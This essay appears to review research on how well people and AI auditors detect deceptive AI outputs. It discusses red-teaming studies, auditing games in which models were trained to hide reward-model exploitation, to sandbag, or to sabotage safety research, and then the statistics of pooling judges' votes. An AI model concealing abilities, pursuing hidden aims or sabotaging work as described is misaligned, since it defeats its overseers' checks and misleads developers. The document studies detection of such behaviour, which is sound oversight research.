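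In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a small team of doctoral students and professors who study communication and technology assessed four chatbots' answers to 23 questions over three rounds. When a chatbot planned a journey without giving a proper timetable, one evaluator gave it the lowest score for relevance, another an average score and the third the highest. They all gave another answer the same score, but one thought it was out of date, one incomplete and one off topic, and their scores would still have counted as perfect agreement in a kappa calculation.

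All three evaluators also failed to report the same error, even though the questions in that round were designed to provoke errors and the form included a question about them. When asked what had changed in a UNESCO charter on AI education, Google's Gemini correctly replied that no such charter existed, but then listed changes anyway. Across the study, evaluators tended to reward long answers with many references, whether or not the references were good. The study had too few evaluators, and changed the form in the last round, so it can't show whether the person who noticed more problems was reliably better, but it does show that academic expertise in a related field isn't enough to prevent these mistakes.

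### Items nobody can mark

Someone can establish the right answer for a made-up charter or a faulty program and score raters against it. This is much harder when the question is whether a model meant to mislead. Smith and colleagues describe two ways a label can go wrong besides the difficulty of telling strategy from reflex.

Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether an answer is a lie or a story, because the model may be playing a part. One scenario in MASK, a test of honesty in AI models, casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also described itself snapping to attention and keeping a straight face, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be likely to write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. Asad and colleagues took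 334 of their test items from other parts of MASK.

A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, but it readily dropped its roles from MASK when told to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues think the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about which model it was. If so, the claim was sincere, and an annotator would be right to mark it false but might be wrong to mark it deceptive.

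Researchers could partly get around this problem by labelling only statements that a model believes to be false, but they would still need to find out what it believes. They could also rely on the model's written reasoning, which Smith and colleagues consider a sound source of labels for current models when it states an intention to deceive. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and a deceptive answer would be labelled honest if the model hadn't written down its plan. An annotator who did well on such a test may have shown only that they can recognise stated intentions.

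Researchers could also train a belief into a model and then train the model to hide it, but they would have to check that the model really held the belief, which gets harder as the model gets better at hiding it. Studying models as they carry out tasks gives more evidence, because a model's actions can contradict its words, but it also leaves more possible explanations for what the model did.

The remaining option is to test people on simple cases and hope their skill carries over to difficult ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule out that this could work for automated detectors, but nobody could confirm it, for detectors or for people, without some difficult cases whose labels are reliable. A developer can certify an annotator as an expert at catching invented citations because it can look the citations up, but experience and agreement with colleagues aren't enough to certify anyone as an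 expert on items whose right answers nobody knows.

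## Red teams and auditors searching for hidden behaviour

Red teamers and auditors choose what to ask a model and how long to keep asking, so their results depend on persistence and access to the model as well as on judgment.

### A crowd of 324 red teamers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is a large early record of how much red teamers differ. In this Anthropic study, 324 American crowdworkers talked to the company's models and tried to get harmful responses. They rated their own success after each of 38,961 attempts and judged about 35% successful.

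About 50 of the crowdworkers made roughly 80% of the attempts, or some 620 each, compared with about 28 for each of the others. If they had all been equally skilled and succeeded 35% of the time, each of the 50 would have had about 217 successes and each of the others about ten. Ranking them by number of successes would then have made the 50 look more skilled when they had only made more attempts. Most of the crowdworkers were also paid by the set of conversations, which encouraged volume, and some reused the same template with little thought.

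To separate skill from effort, Ganguli and colleagues estimated the average harmfulness of the responses each person obtained. They adjusted for the model the person was talking to, the harmfulness of the person's stated plan, and the website that had supplied the worker. Some people were still much more effective than others. Persistence alone can't explain this, because the estimate is an average per attempt. Luck is also unlikely to explain the results of the prolific group. If true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 28 attempts would measure them with a reliability of about 0.56, and 620 attempts with a reliability of about 0.97.

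It is less clear what the estimate measures. An AI model trained on the red teamers' own choices between pairs of responses scored how harmful the responses were. Anyone good at finding a kind of harm that the others rarely recognised would have scored poorly. The red teamers also chose their own topics, some of which were easier than others.

People also disagreed about what counted as a success. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations on the five-point scale the red teamers had used. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.32 for the reviewers and the original red teamer together. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the red teamer. A self-reported success rate therefore partly reflects how generously people rate themselves.

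Early luck could also keep one red-teamer ahead of an equally able one for the rest of a session. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people probed models for bias against groups they belonged to. They struggled at first but improved markedly after their first success, partly by reusing what had worked.

### Four teams and one hidden aim

Success is easier to judge in an auditing game because the right answer is known. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models by exploiting flaws in how those models score answers, and to keep this aim secret. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the aim.

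The three successful teams could examine the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and search its training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies.

The fourth team's limited access is the obvious explanation for its failure, but its members may also have been less skilled than the others, or unlucky. If access had made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a one in four chance that it was the fourth. The team couldn't try again with full access, because by then its members would have known the answer. To separate talent from access, researchers would need several models with different hidden aims, and would have to vary which teams got full access to which models.

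AI agents can play the same game many times because each run starts with no memory of the last. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, agents did this with different tools, and a single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of runs. The most useful tools were those for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data, which the fourth team lacked. This makes lack of access a more convincing explanation for that team's failure, though Anthropic warns that agents sometimes fail in ways people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation.

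*AuditBench* gives a more dramatic example of what a tool can do. Its 56 models have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, one of which is subtle opposition to AI regulation. In one group of models, an AI agent never found this behaviour with its default tools, but it succeeded 88% of the time when it also had a program that answers questions about a model's internal activity. However, tools that revealed good evidence often failed to improve the agent's results because it used them too little or couldn't tell which evidence mattered, so skill still matters when everybody has the same tools.

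### Models that hide their abilities

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also tested whether auditors would wrongly accuse honest models. "Sandbagging" means concealing an ability during a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to work out which ones did.

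After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and judged one of the two sandbagging models to be honest. Random guessing would do that badly about one time in five.

The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. Training on a single correct example was enough to bring out a sandbagger's hidden ability. This helped them catch the sandbagger they had missed and clear one honest model. But they became unsure about the other sandbagger, which they had correctly suspected, and finished with two of the five models judged correctly. They ran out of time to train every model on every task. According to Taylor and colleagues' later analysis, doing so would probably have exposed that sandbagger and cleared another honest model.

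One auditor did much better in an Anthropic game. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the game, which used five models, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. Samuel Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, classified all five correctly within two hours, with help from an AI agent that had already produced about 2,100 test conversations.

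The agent's summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but lost them among thousands of others when it calculated averages. Bowman found these two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. That took good judgment about what to read, but it doesn't show that he has a rare talent. Nobody else attempted the task, and Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Some of them stated their intentions outright. The auditors in the sandbagging game faced opponents who had designed the models to fool them, so we can't learn much about who is the better auditor by comparing the two results.

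### Comparing 25 auditors

These games had too few auditors to compare individuals. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) recruited 25 auditors, with varying experience of machine learning and AI safety, for *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out ten experiments honestly and then produced 12 sabotaged versions of them, playing a future AI that wants to mislead its developers. Auditors had 90 minutes to examine the record of each experiment. They could use AI assistants and run their own experiments, and they learned the correct answer after each audit.

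The auditors did little better than chance. In a randomly chosen pair of audits, one of a sabotaged record and one of an honest record, the auditor of the sabotaged record was more suspicious about 59% of the time. This is equivalent to a d′ of about 0.3, close to the 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found for lie detection. Auditors fully identified only 17% of the planted flaws they could have found. For 16 of the 33 flaws, no auditor made even a partial identification.

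Whether a flaw was caught often depended more on the flaw than on the auditor. In one sabotaged experiment, four of the five auditors fully identified the same serious flaw and the fifth identified part of it, but none noticed the other two serious flaws. An exceptional auditor might have found those, but only three to six auditors reviewed each record, so such a person would have seen only some of the records.

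Shenoy and colleagues compared the 14 people who completed at least three audits, using a version of the Brier score in which always answering 50% gives 0.25. Their averages ranged from 0.184 to 0.388, and the middle half fell between 0.210 and 0.330, a range of 0.12. Luck alone could produce nearly as wide a spread. Suppose all 14 were equally poor, always putting the chance of sabotage at 30% or 70% and leaning the right way half the time. Each audit would then score 0.09 when they leaned the right way and 0.49 when they didn't. Since they completed about six audits each, the middle half of their averages would span about 0.11 by chance.

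Shenoy and colleagues likewise conclude that their data don't establish stable differences in skill. People who had completed more audits did no better, despite the feedback, and performance wasn't clearly linked to experience. But few people did many audits, and only 15 of those whose scores could be compared answered the questions about experience. Shenoy and colleagues still think auditors with more experience of AI safety research might do significantly better.

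### AI auditors on the same material

Shenoy and colleagues also gave the records to nine AI models. The table shows the average number of the flaws each auditor identified per report, with half credit for partial answers.

| Auditor | Serious flaws | Minor flaws |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI assistance | 25% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 19% |
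| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 30% |

The best AI models probably outperformed the people, but there were only ten research questions, so the differences could be due to chance. The people had some advantages, since the AI auditors couldn't run experiments and received no feedback. But the people could only use AI assistants released by June 2026, which excluded Astra and Fable 5.1.

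The result for Opus 4.8 reflects worst on human auditors. Under the main rules, they received two of its audits of each record before they began, yet their own reports were slightly less complete on average than one of those audits. They mentioned the supplied audits as useful in only 21 of 93 write-ups. However, human auditors fully identified one flaw that none of the nine models found even in part.

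In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues wrote that people were still the best at detecting problems in auditing games. Bowman's result from January 2026 fits that view, but by November 2026 that view no longer clearly held for sabotaged research. There is no equally recent comparison of people and AI for hidden aims. AI agents succeeded on *AuditBench* about 37% of the time by default and over 50% with the best tools, but there are no human results for it.

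AI assistance can also help ordinary people find far more failures. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 people to look for failures in AI shopping assistants. On average, 4.0% of their attempts succeeded without AI help and 14.2% with it. But participants often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with few changes, so a high score with AI help may be weak evidence of the person's own skill.

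### Choosing red teamers

AI developers publish little about how they choose red teamers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no standards for disclosing details of red teaming. In 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reported internal, external and automated testing, and the company's safety overview described tests based partly on requests that human red teamers wrote.

The published descriptions tend to classify people by background. Ganguli and colleagues note that OpenAI chose subject experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier studies by the number of participants and by whether they were experienced red teamers, subject experts, crowdworkers or members of the general public.

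There is a good case for choosing experts. Ganguli and colleagues couldn't tell whether their crowdworkers knew enough about subjects such as chemistry to judge whether some responses were dangerous. None of the crowdworkers' attempts tested the models' ability to write code, and Anthropic's staff informally found kinds of failure that the crowdworkers had missed. Park and colleagues mention mushroom-foraging books, suspected of being AI-generated, that recommended identifying species by smell or taste. A general reader might find that advice plausible, but experts on fungi consider it life-threatening.

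It is harder to say how much of the experts' success comes from expertise. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* reports that expert teams explored risks in more detail, but also had fewer limits on time and computing power. The game with four teams has the same problem.

The argument for broad and varied groups is that nobody can think of everything. Park and colleagues cite research in which everyday users found failures that experts had missed, especially ones that arise only in particular situations. *STAR* (2024) argues that people's race, gender and region influence what they consider harmful, and that a majority vote can discard the judgment of the few who recognise a problem from experience. Most red teams have lacked this variety. Of the 115 crowdworkers who answered Ganguli and colleagues' survey, 82% were white and none was under 25. Anthropic collected the data anonymously, so it couldn't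 check whether people of different backgrounds found different problems.

These arguments apply to different kinds of deceptive output. Experts are better suited to catching false statements in their own subject. Ordinary users are more likely to ask typical questions, and so to come across the misleading answers that a developer's customers will see. Neither argument requires any individual to be exceptionally talented.

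### The cost of a retest

No developer or institute appears to have published retest results for individual red teamers or auditors. Anthropic released its 2022 red-teaming data, so an easy first step would be to check whether the crowdworkers who did best in one half of their attempts also did best in the other half. That would show whether they were consistent, but not whether they could find problems in a new model.

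Retesting auditors takes much more work, because every test needs a new hidden behaviour. If auditors find the behaviour half the time on average, and their true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, measuring those rates with a reliability of 0.90 would take about 216 models per auditor. At 90 minutes per model, that is 324 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it would take about 47 models and 70 hours. *AuditBench* has enough models for the 47-model test, but they share only 14 behaviours, and an auditor who has found one of them will know to look for it in later models.

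## Picking a few judges or pooling many

Measuring one auditor's skill can take weeks, and the auditor who qualifies may be only slightly better than the rest. A developer could instead spend that time having several people judge each output and vote. How much this helps depends on how good the judges are and whether they make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose an odd number of judges, n, each have a probability p of being right about an item, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right whenever more than half of the judges are, so

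chance that the majority is right = sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for every k above n ÷ 2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. For five judges who are each right 70% of the time, the chances of exactly three, four and five being right are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to about 84%.

| Accuracy of each judge | Vote of 5 | Vote of 9 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
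| 54% | 57% | 60% | 66% |
| 60% | 68% | 73% | 85% |
| 70% | 84% | 90% | 98% |

Majority voting improves accuracy much more when the individual judges are good. Reaching 85% accuracy takes about 25 judges who are each right 60% of the time, but about 170 who are each right 54% of the time, the average for lie detection.

### Mistakes that everyone makes

In practice, people's mistakes are often related. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes a crowd whose guesses at the height of the Eiffel Tower averaged 344 metres, close to the true 324. The same crowd's guesses at the number of Roman emperors averaged 19.5, when there were 134, probably because people thought only of the famous ones, a mistake that a larger crowd would also make.

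Suppose a fifth of a model's outputs fool everybody, and each judge is right on 75% of the rest. Each judge then scores 60%, but no crowd's vote can be right more than 80% of the time. A trial with five judges would not reveal this limit, because their vote would be right 72% of the time, better than the 68% in the table.

In this example, unanimous votes would be right only 49% of the time, because most of them would be on outputs that fooled everyone. Votes of four to one would be right 96% of the time, so a developer can't assume that a bigger majority is more trustworthy. Lee and Lee (2017) compared nine domains in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions* and found that the relationship took many different forms.

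Adding judges can make a vote less accurate. Suppose judges are right 85% of the time on three-fifths of the items and 40% of the time on the others. One judge alone would be right 67% of the time, a vote of five or seven 71%, and a vote of 25 only 66%, because the larger group gets the harder items wrong more often. *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016), by Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute and her colleagues, similarly found that groups of about five to seven are likely to outperform larger ones on qualitative decisions, such as which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms.

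Pooled accuracy seems to have a low limit in lie detection too, because some speakers are much more believable than others. If the share of judges who believe a speaker follows a normal curve, Bond and DePaulo's figures imply that the majority vote of an unlimited crowd would be right about 61% of the time. It would catch only 40% of lies, fewer than a single judge does, because most liars convince more than half of their judges.

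### Raising the alarm with fewer votes

A majority vote strengthens whatever leaning people already have. The untrained viewers recognised only 31% of AI-generated faces individually, and would recognise about 18% if they voted in groups of five.

One remedy is a quorum rule, which flags an item once a set share of judges are suspicious, even if they are a minority. Wolf, Krause and colleagues explain in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (2015) that this threshold must lie between the judges' average false-alarm rate and their average hit rate. For example, if cautious judges with a hit rate of 31% and a false-alarm rate of 10% read 1,000 outputs, 50 of them deceptive, the threshold would have to lie between 10% and 31%.

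| Rule | Deceptive outputs caught (of 50) | Honest outputs flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 16 | 95 |
| At least three of five suspicious | 9 | 8 |
| At least two of five suspicious | 25 | 77 |
| At least one of five suspicious | 42 | 389 |

Requiring two judges to be suspicious catches more deceptive outputs and raises fewer false alarms than relying on one judge. Acting when any judge is suspicious catches about 18 more deceptive outputs than the two-judge rule but adds about 310 false alarms, so it is better only if a missed deception does more harm than about 18 false alarms. No threshold would have helped the people judging faces, who labeled real faces as fake more often than fake ones.

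Wolf and colleagues tested these rules on 101 American radiologists who had judged 182 mammograms. On average, the radiologists recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without. Depending on the threshold, groups of five either recalled 86.1% of the women with cancer at a similar false-alarm rate or cut false alarms to 22.6% at a similar hit rate. Randomly chosen groups also did better on average than their best member, although the gains levelled off at around nine radiologists.

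These gains are well short of what the formula predicts. If the radiologists' mistakes had been unrelated, a majority of five would have had a hit rate of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 21%. The real groups achieved a little over a third of that improvement in d′, presumably because some tumours are hard for everyone to see.

### The best judge, a select few or everyone

In January 2006 the *Wall Street Journal* named Sung Won Sohn as the most accurate of about 50 economists over the previous six months. For the next six months, Sohn's forecasts ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) uses this case to introduce a comparison of three strategies: following the person with the best record, averaging everyone's forecasts, and averaging the forecasts of the few with the best records.

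They used 40 sets of laboratory data, in which nearly 1,400 people estimated quantities such as temperatures and prices, and about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators between 1969 and 2009. The table gives each strategy's error as a share of the average person's error, so lower is better. The figures for select crowds are averages over groups of two to ten people.

| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
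|---|---|---|
| Best person last time | 88% | 85% |
| Best person over all earlier rounds | 75% | 90% |
| Average of everyone | 63% | 79% |
| Select crowd, chosen on the last round | 66% | 74% |
| Select crowd, chosen on all earlier rounds | 58% | 76% |

Averaging everyone's judgments usually beat following the best person. Averaging a select crowd, chosen by past record, did about as well as averaging everyone, and sometimes better, but the number of people needed depended on how much of their record was available. When only the last round was available, three economists were enough to beat the full panel, but no select crowd in the laboratory data beat the full group.

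The final version, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), extended the analysis to 90 data sets and recommended averaging about five people. Jack Soll says in *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, that the method suits pools of about 30 to 100 people. Among the economic forecasters, the ten with the best records over the previous five quarters were more accurate than everyone's forecasts combined. Selection also works with other ways of collecting forecasts. *Crowd Prediction Systems* found that elite forecasters kept their advantage in both polls and prediction markets.

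People tend to choose too few judges. Mannes and colleagues had 80 students bet on the forecasts of 11 economists over 24 rounds. Students whose only options were one economist or the average of all 11 chose one economist 80% of the time. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by always taking the average, even though half of them could also choose small groups. Many people apparently misunderstand averaging. When Mannes and colleagues described five forecasters whose typical errors were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, 67 of 96 people expected their average forecast to be off by 30. But some forecasts would be too high and others too low, so the errors would partly cancel out.

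Errors can't cancel in that way when judges answer only "honest" or "deceptive". A developer could ask for probabilities instead, or pick the judges and have them vote, as Russell and colleagues did with their five text detectors.

Adding weaker judges to a strong one can make a vote less accurate. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, their majority vote is right only 79% of the time. The two weaker judges would each have to be right more than 75% of the time for the vote to beat the best judge.

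Ralf Kurvers and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, groups outperformed their best member only when the members were similarly accurate, and relying on the best doctor was better when abilities differed too much. This held for majority votes and for adopting the most confident doctor's diagnosis. Wolf and colleagues' random groups of radiologists did well on average, so most of the groups must have had members of similar enough accuracy.

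A crowd of less qualified people can match an expert. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, single non-experts were right 58.6% of the time, groups of eight non-experts 68.5%, and single experts 68.4%. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) combined doctors' lists of possible diagnoses for online cases. Groups of non-specialists did better than individual specialists in the specialists' own fields. An expert on skin lesions is therefore worth up to about eight times the price of a non-expert, unless the developer would pool experts as well.

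Pooling also makes results depend less on who judges an item. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues found in *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy* that combining five experts' decisions reduced the variation in hit rates by 52% in breast cancer diagnosis, 54% in skin cancer diagnosis and 41% in fingerprint analysis.

### Choosing people who agree with others

A developer that wants a select crowd but has no answer key can look at who agrees with whom, as Dawid and Skene's method does. If two judges' mistakes are unrelated,

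expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

where p and q are their accuracies. Better judges therefore agree with others more often, as long as the others are right more than half the time.

In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) tested this on four groups by measuring the rank correlation between people's accuracy and their average agreement with the others.

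| Judges | Task | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | 108 skin lesions | 0.83 |
| 90 Good Judgment Project forecasters | 94 world events | 0.84 |
| 99 people | Which of two cities is larger, 1,000 times | 0.84 |

Measuring how often people agreed with each other over about 20 to 30 decisions was enough to identify those who did well on other items. This method needs no right answers, so it is much cheaper than an ordinary test. However, it was tested on groups whose members differed substantially in accuracy and were right well over half the time. If a judge's colleagues are right 70% of the time, a judge who is 90% accurate would agree with them 12 percentage points more often than one who is 60% accurate. If the colleagues are right only 54% of the time, the difference is 2.4 points, and it would take far more than 30 items to tell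 the two judges apart. If most people are wrong, as the face viewers were, the best judge will agree with the others least often.

The method also didn't find people who could solve the cases the 2019 study calls "wicked", where the majority is wrong. These may be the cases that matter most for deceptive AI outputs. Drazen Prelec and colleagues have proposed asking people to predict how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted. If annotators predict that 15% of them will call an output deceptive and 30% do, that minority may know something the majority doesn't.

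### Talking before deciding

Judges can also discuss what they noticed instead of voting separately. Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley (2015) asked individuals and groups of three to decide whether people on video were lying. Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village* reports that the groups did better in every comparison. They recognised 63.9% of lies, compared with 51.2% for individuals, but were hardly better on truths. According to Business Standard (2015), when the lies had high stakes, groups were right 53.2% of the time and individuals 48.7%, so discussion still left groups close to chance.

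Counting votes can't explain the larger gain. If three people each recognise 51.2% of lies and make unrelated mistakes, their majority will recognise about 52%. It's also unlikely that the groups simply deferred to their best member. If the ability to detect lies has a standard deviation of 3 points, which is at the high end of what Bond and DePaulo's data suggest, the best of three people would be only about 2.5 points better than average. The remaining explanation, which Epley favours, is that members pointed out things the others had missed.

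Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, and related experiments have had mixed results. In *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues describe two other studies in which groups did better than individuals and two in which they didn't. One of the latter two used only two speakers.

Their own experiment used 16 written accounts of holidays, half of them invented. Participants judged each account, read the verdicts and reasons of one to 13 other people, and then judged it again. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points across the four group sizes. Gains tended to be greater with larger groups, but the effect of size wasn't statistically significant. The comparison with people who had read only a summary of the account also fell just short of significance (p = 0.051).

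The participants seem to have wasted most of the advice. The verdicts they read were right about 70% of the time. If the mistakes in those verdicts were unrelated, a majority vote of 13 would have been right about 93% of the time. Shared mistakes would lower that figure, though probably less than usual because Hamlin and colleagues had chosen accounts of similar difficulty. Yet participants who saw 13 verdicts were right only 68% of the time after reading them, and the number of people who disagreed with a participant didn't predict whether that participant switched. A developer could let its judges exchange reasons and then count their final votes, instead of leaving each person to decide how much weight to give the others.

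### What screening costs

Whether to search for better judges or add more of them depends on how much people differ in skill, how long the test is and how many outputs need judging. Suppose a developer has 100 candidates who are right 60% of the time on average. It can test them all and have the best five vote, or skip the test and have a larger group vote. The table assumes that the candidates' mistakes are unrelated and that a test answer costs as much as any other judgment.

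| Standard deviation of ability | Test length | Average accuracy of the best five | Accuracy of their vote | Untested judges needed to match it | Outputs before testing becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 20 items | 62% | 71% | 7 | 1,000 |
| 3 points | 200 items | 64% | 75% | 11 | about 3,300 |
| 10 points | 20 items | 74% | 88% | about 35 | about 70 |
| 10 points | 200 items | 79% | 93% | about 55 | 400 |

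The 20-item test takes 2,000 judgments. If abilities vary little, it saves only two judgments per output, so the developer has to check 1,000 outputs to break even. If abilities vary widely, it saves about 30 per output and breaks even after about 70 outputs. In practice testing takes more work than this, because someone has to establish the right answer to every item, and the developer has to test the judges again when a new model makes the old test obsolete.

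How much to spend on accuracy depends on how much harm a missed deception would do. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 outputs are deceptive and that each judgment costs $2.82, as it did for Russell and colleagues. Going from five untested judges to seven would catch only about 1.4 more deceptive outputs per 1,000, at roughly $4,100 each. Where abilities vary widely, using the 20-item test to choose judges would catch about ten more in the first 1,000 outputs, at roughly $560 each, and any further gains on later outputs would cost nothing extra. A developer checking for sabotage would probably want both the test and the extra judges, but neither might be worth the money if the concern is minor exaggeration.

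Voting can require fewer judgments than the size of the panel suggests. Wolf and colleagues suggest having two people judge each case and consulting more only if they disagree. A vote of five can also stop as soon as three judges agree, because the remaining votes can't change the result. If each judge is right 70% of the time, this takes an average of 3.9 judgments.

A compromise between picking a few judges and pooling many equally is to weight each judge by past accuracy. Wolf and colleagues weighted the radiologists' votes with the logarithmic formula used in the Dawid and Skene example, and got slightly better results than with equal votes. In *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, Huang, Broomell and Golman examine how many past judgments are needed before weighting reliably beats a simple average. They note that such weights suit judges whose accuracy is known and stable.

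Weighting judges by their scores on a short test can make the group less accurate than giving them equal votes. Suppose four judges are right 60% of the time and a fifth has scored 90% on 20 items. If that score is taken at face value, the fifth judge gets a weight of 2.20, compared with 1.62 for the other four combined, and so decides every case. But if judges' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the fifth judge's expected accuracy is only 62%. The weighted vote would therefore also be right 62% of the time, compared with 69% for equal votes.

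The developer can avoid this by shrinking each score towards the average before calculating the weights. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the fifth judge's expected accuracy is 74%. With the correct weight, that judge can win with the support of one other person. The vote is then right 75% of the time, compared with 73% for equal votes.

None of this helps with outputs that fool nearly everyone, since a majority will overrule the rare judge who isn't fooled. A developer could find such a judge by including in its test a few deceptions that most candidates are known to miss. Someone who catches 75% of these would almost certainly catch at least one out of four, while most candidates would catch none. If a retest rules out luck, the developer could investigate every output that person flags, even if everyone else votes "honest".
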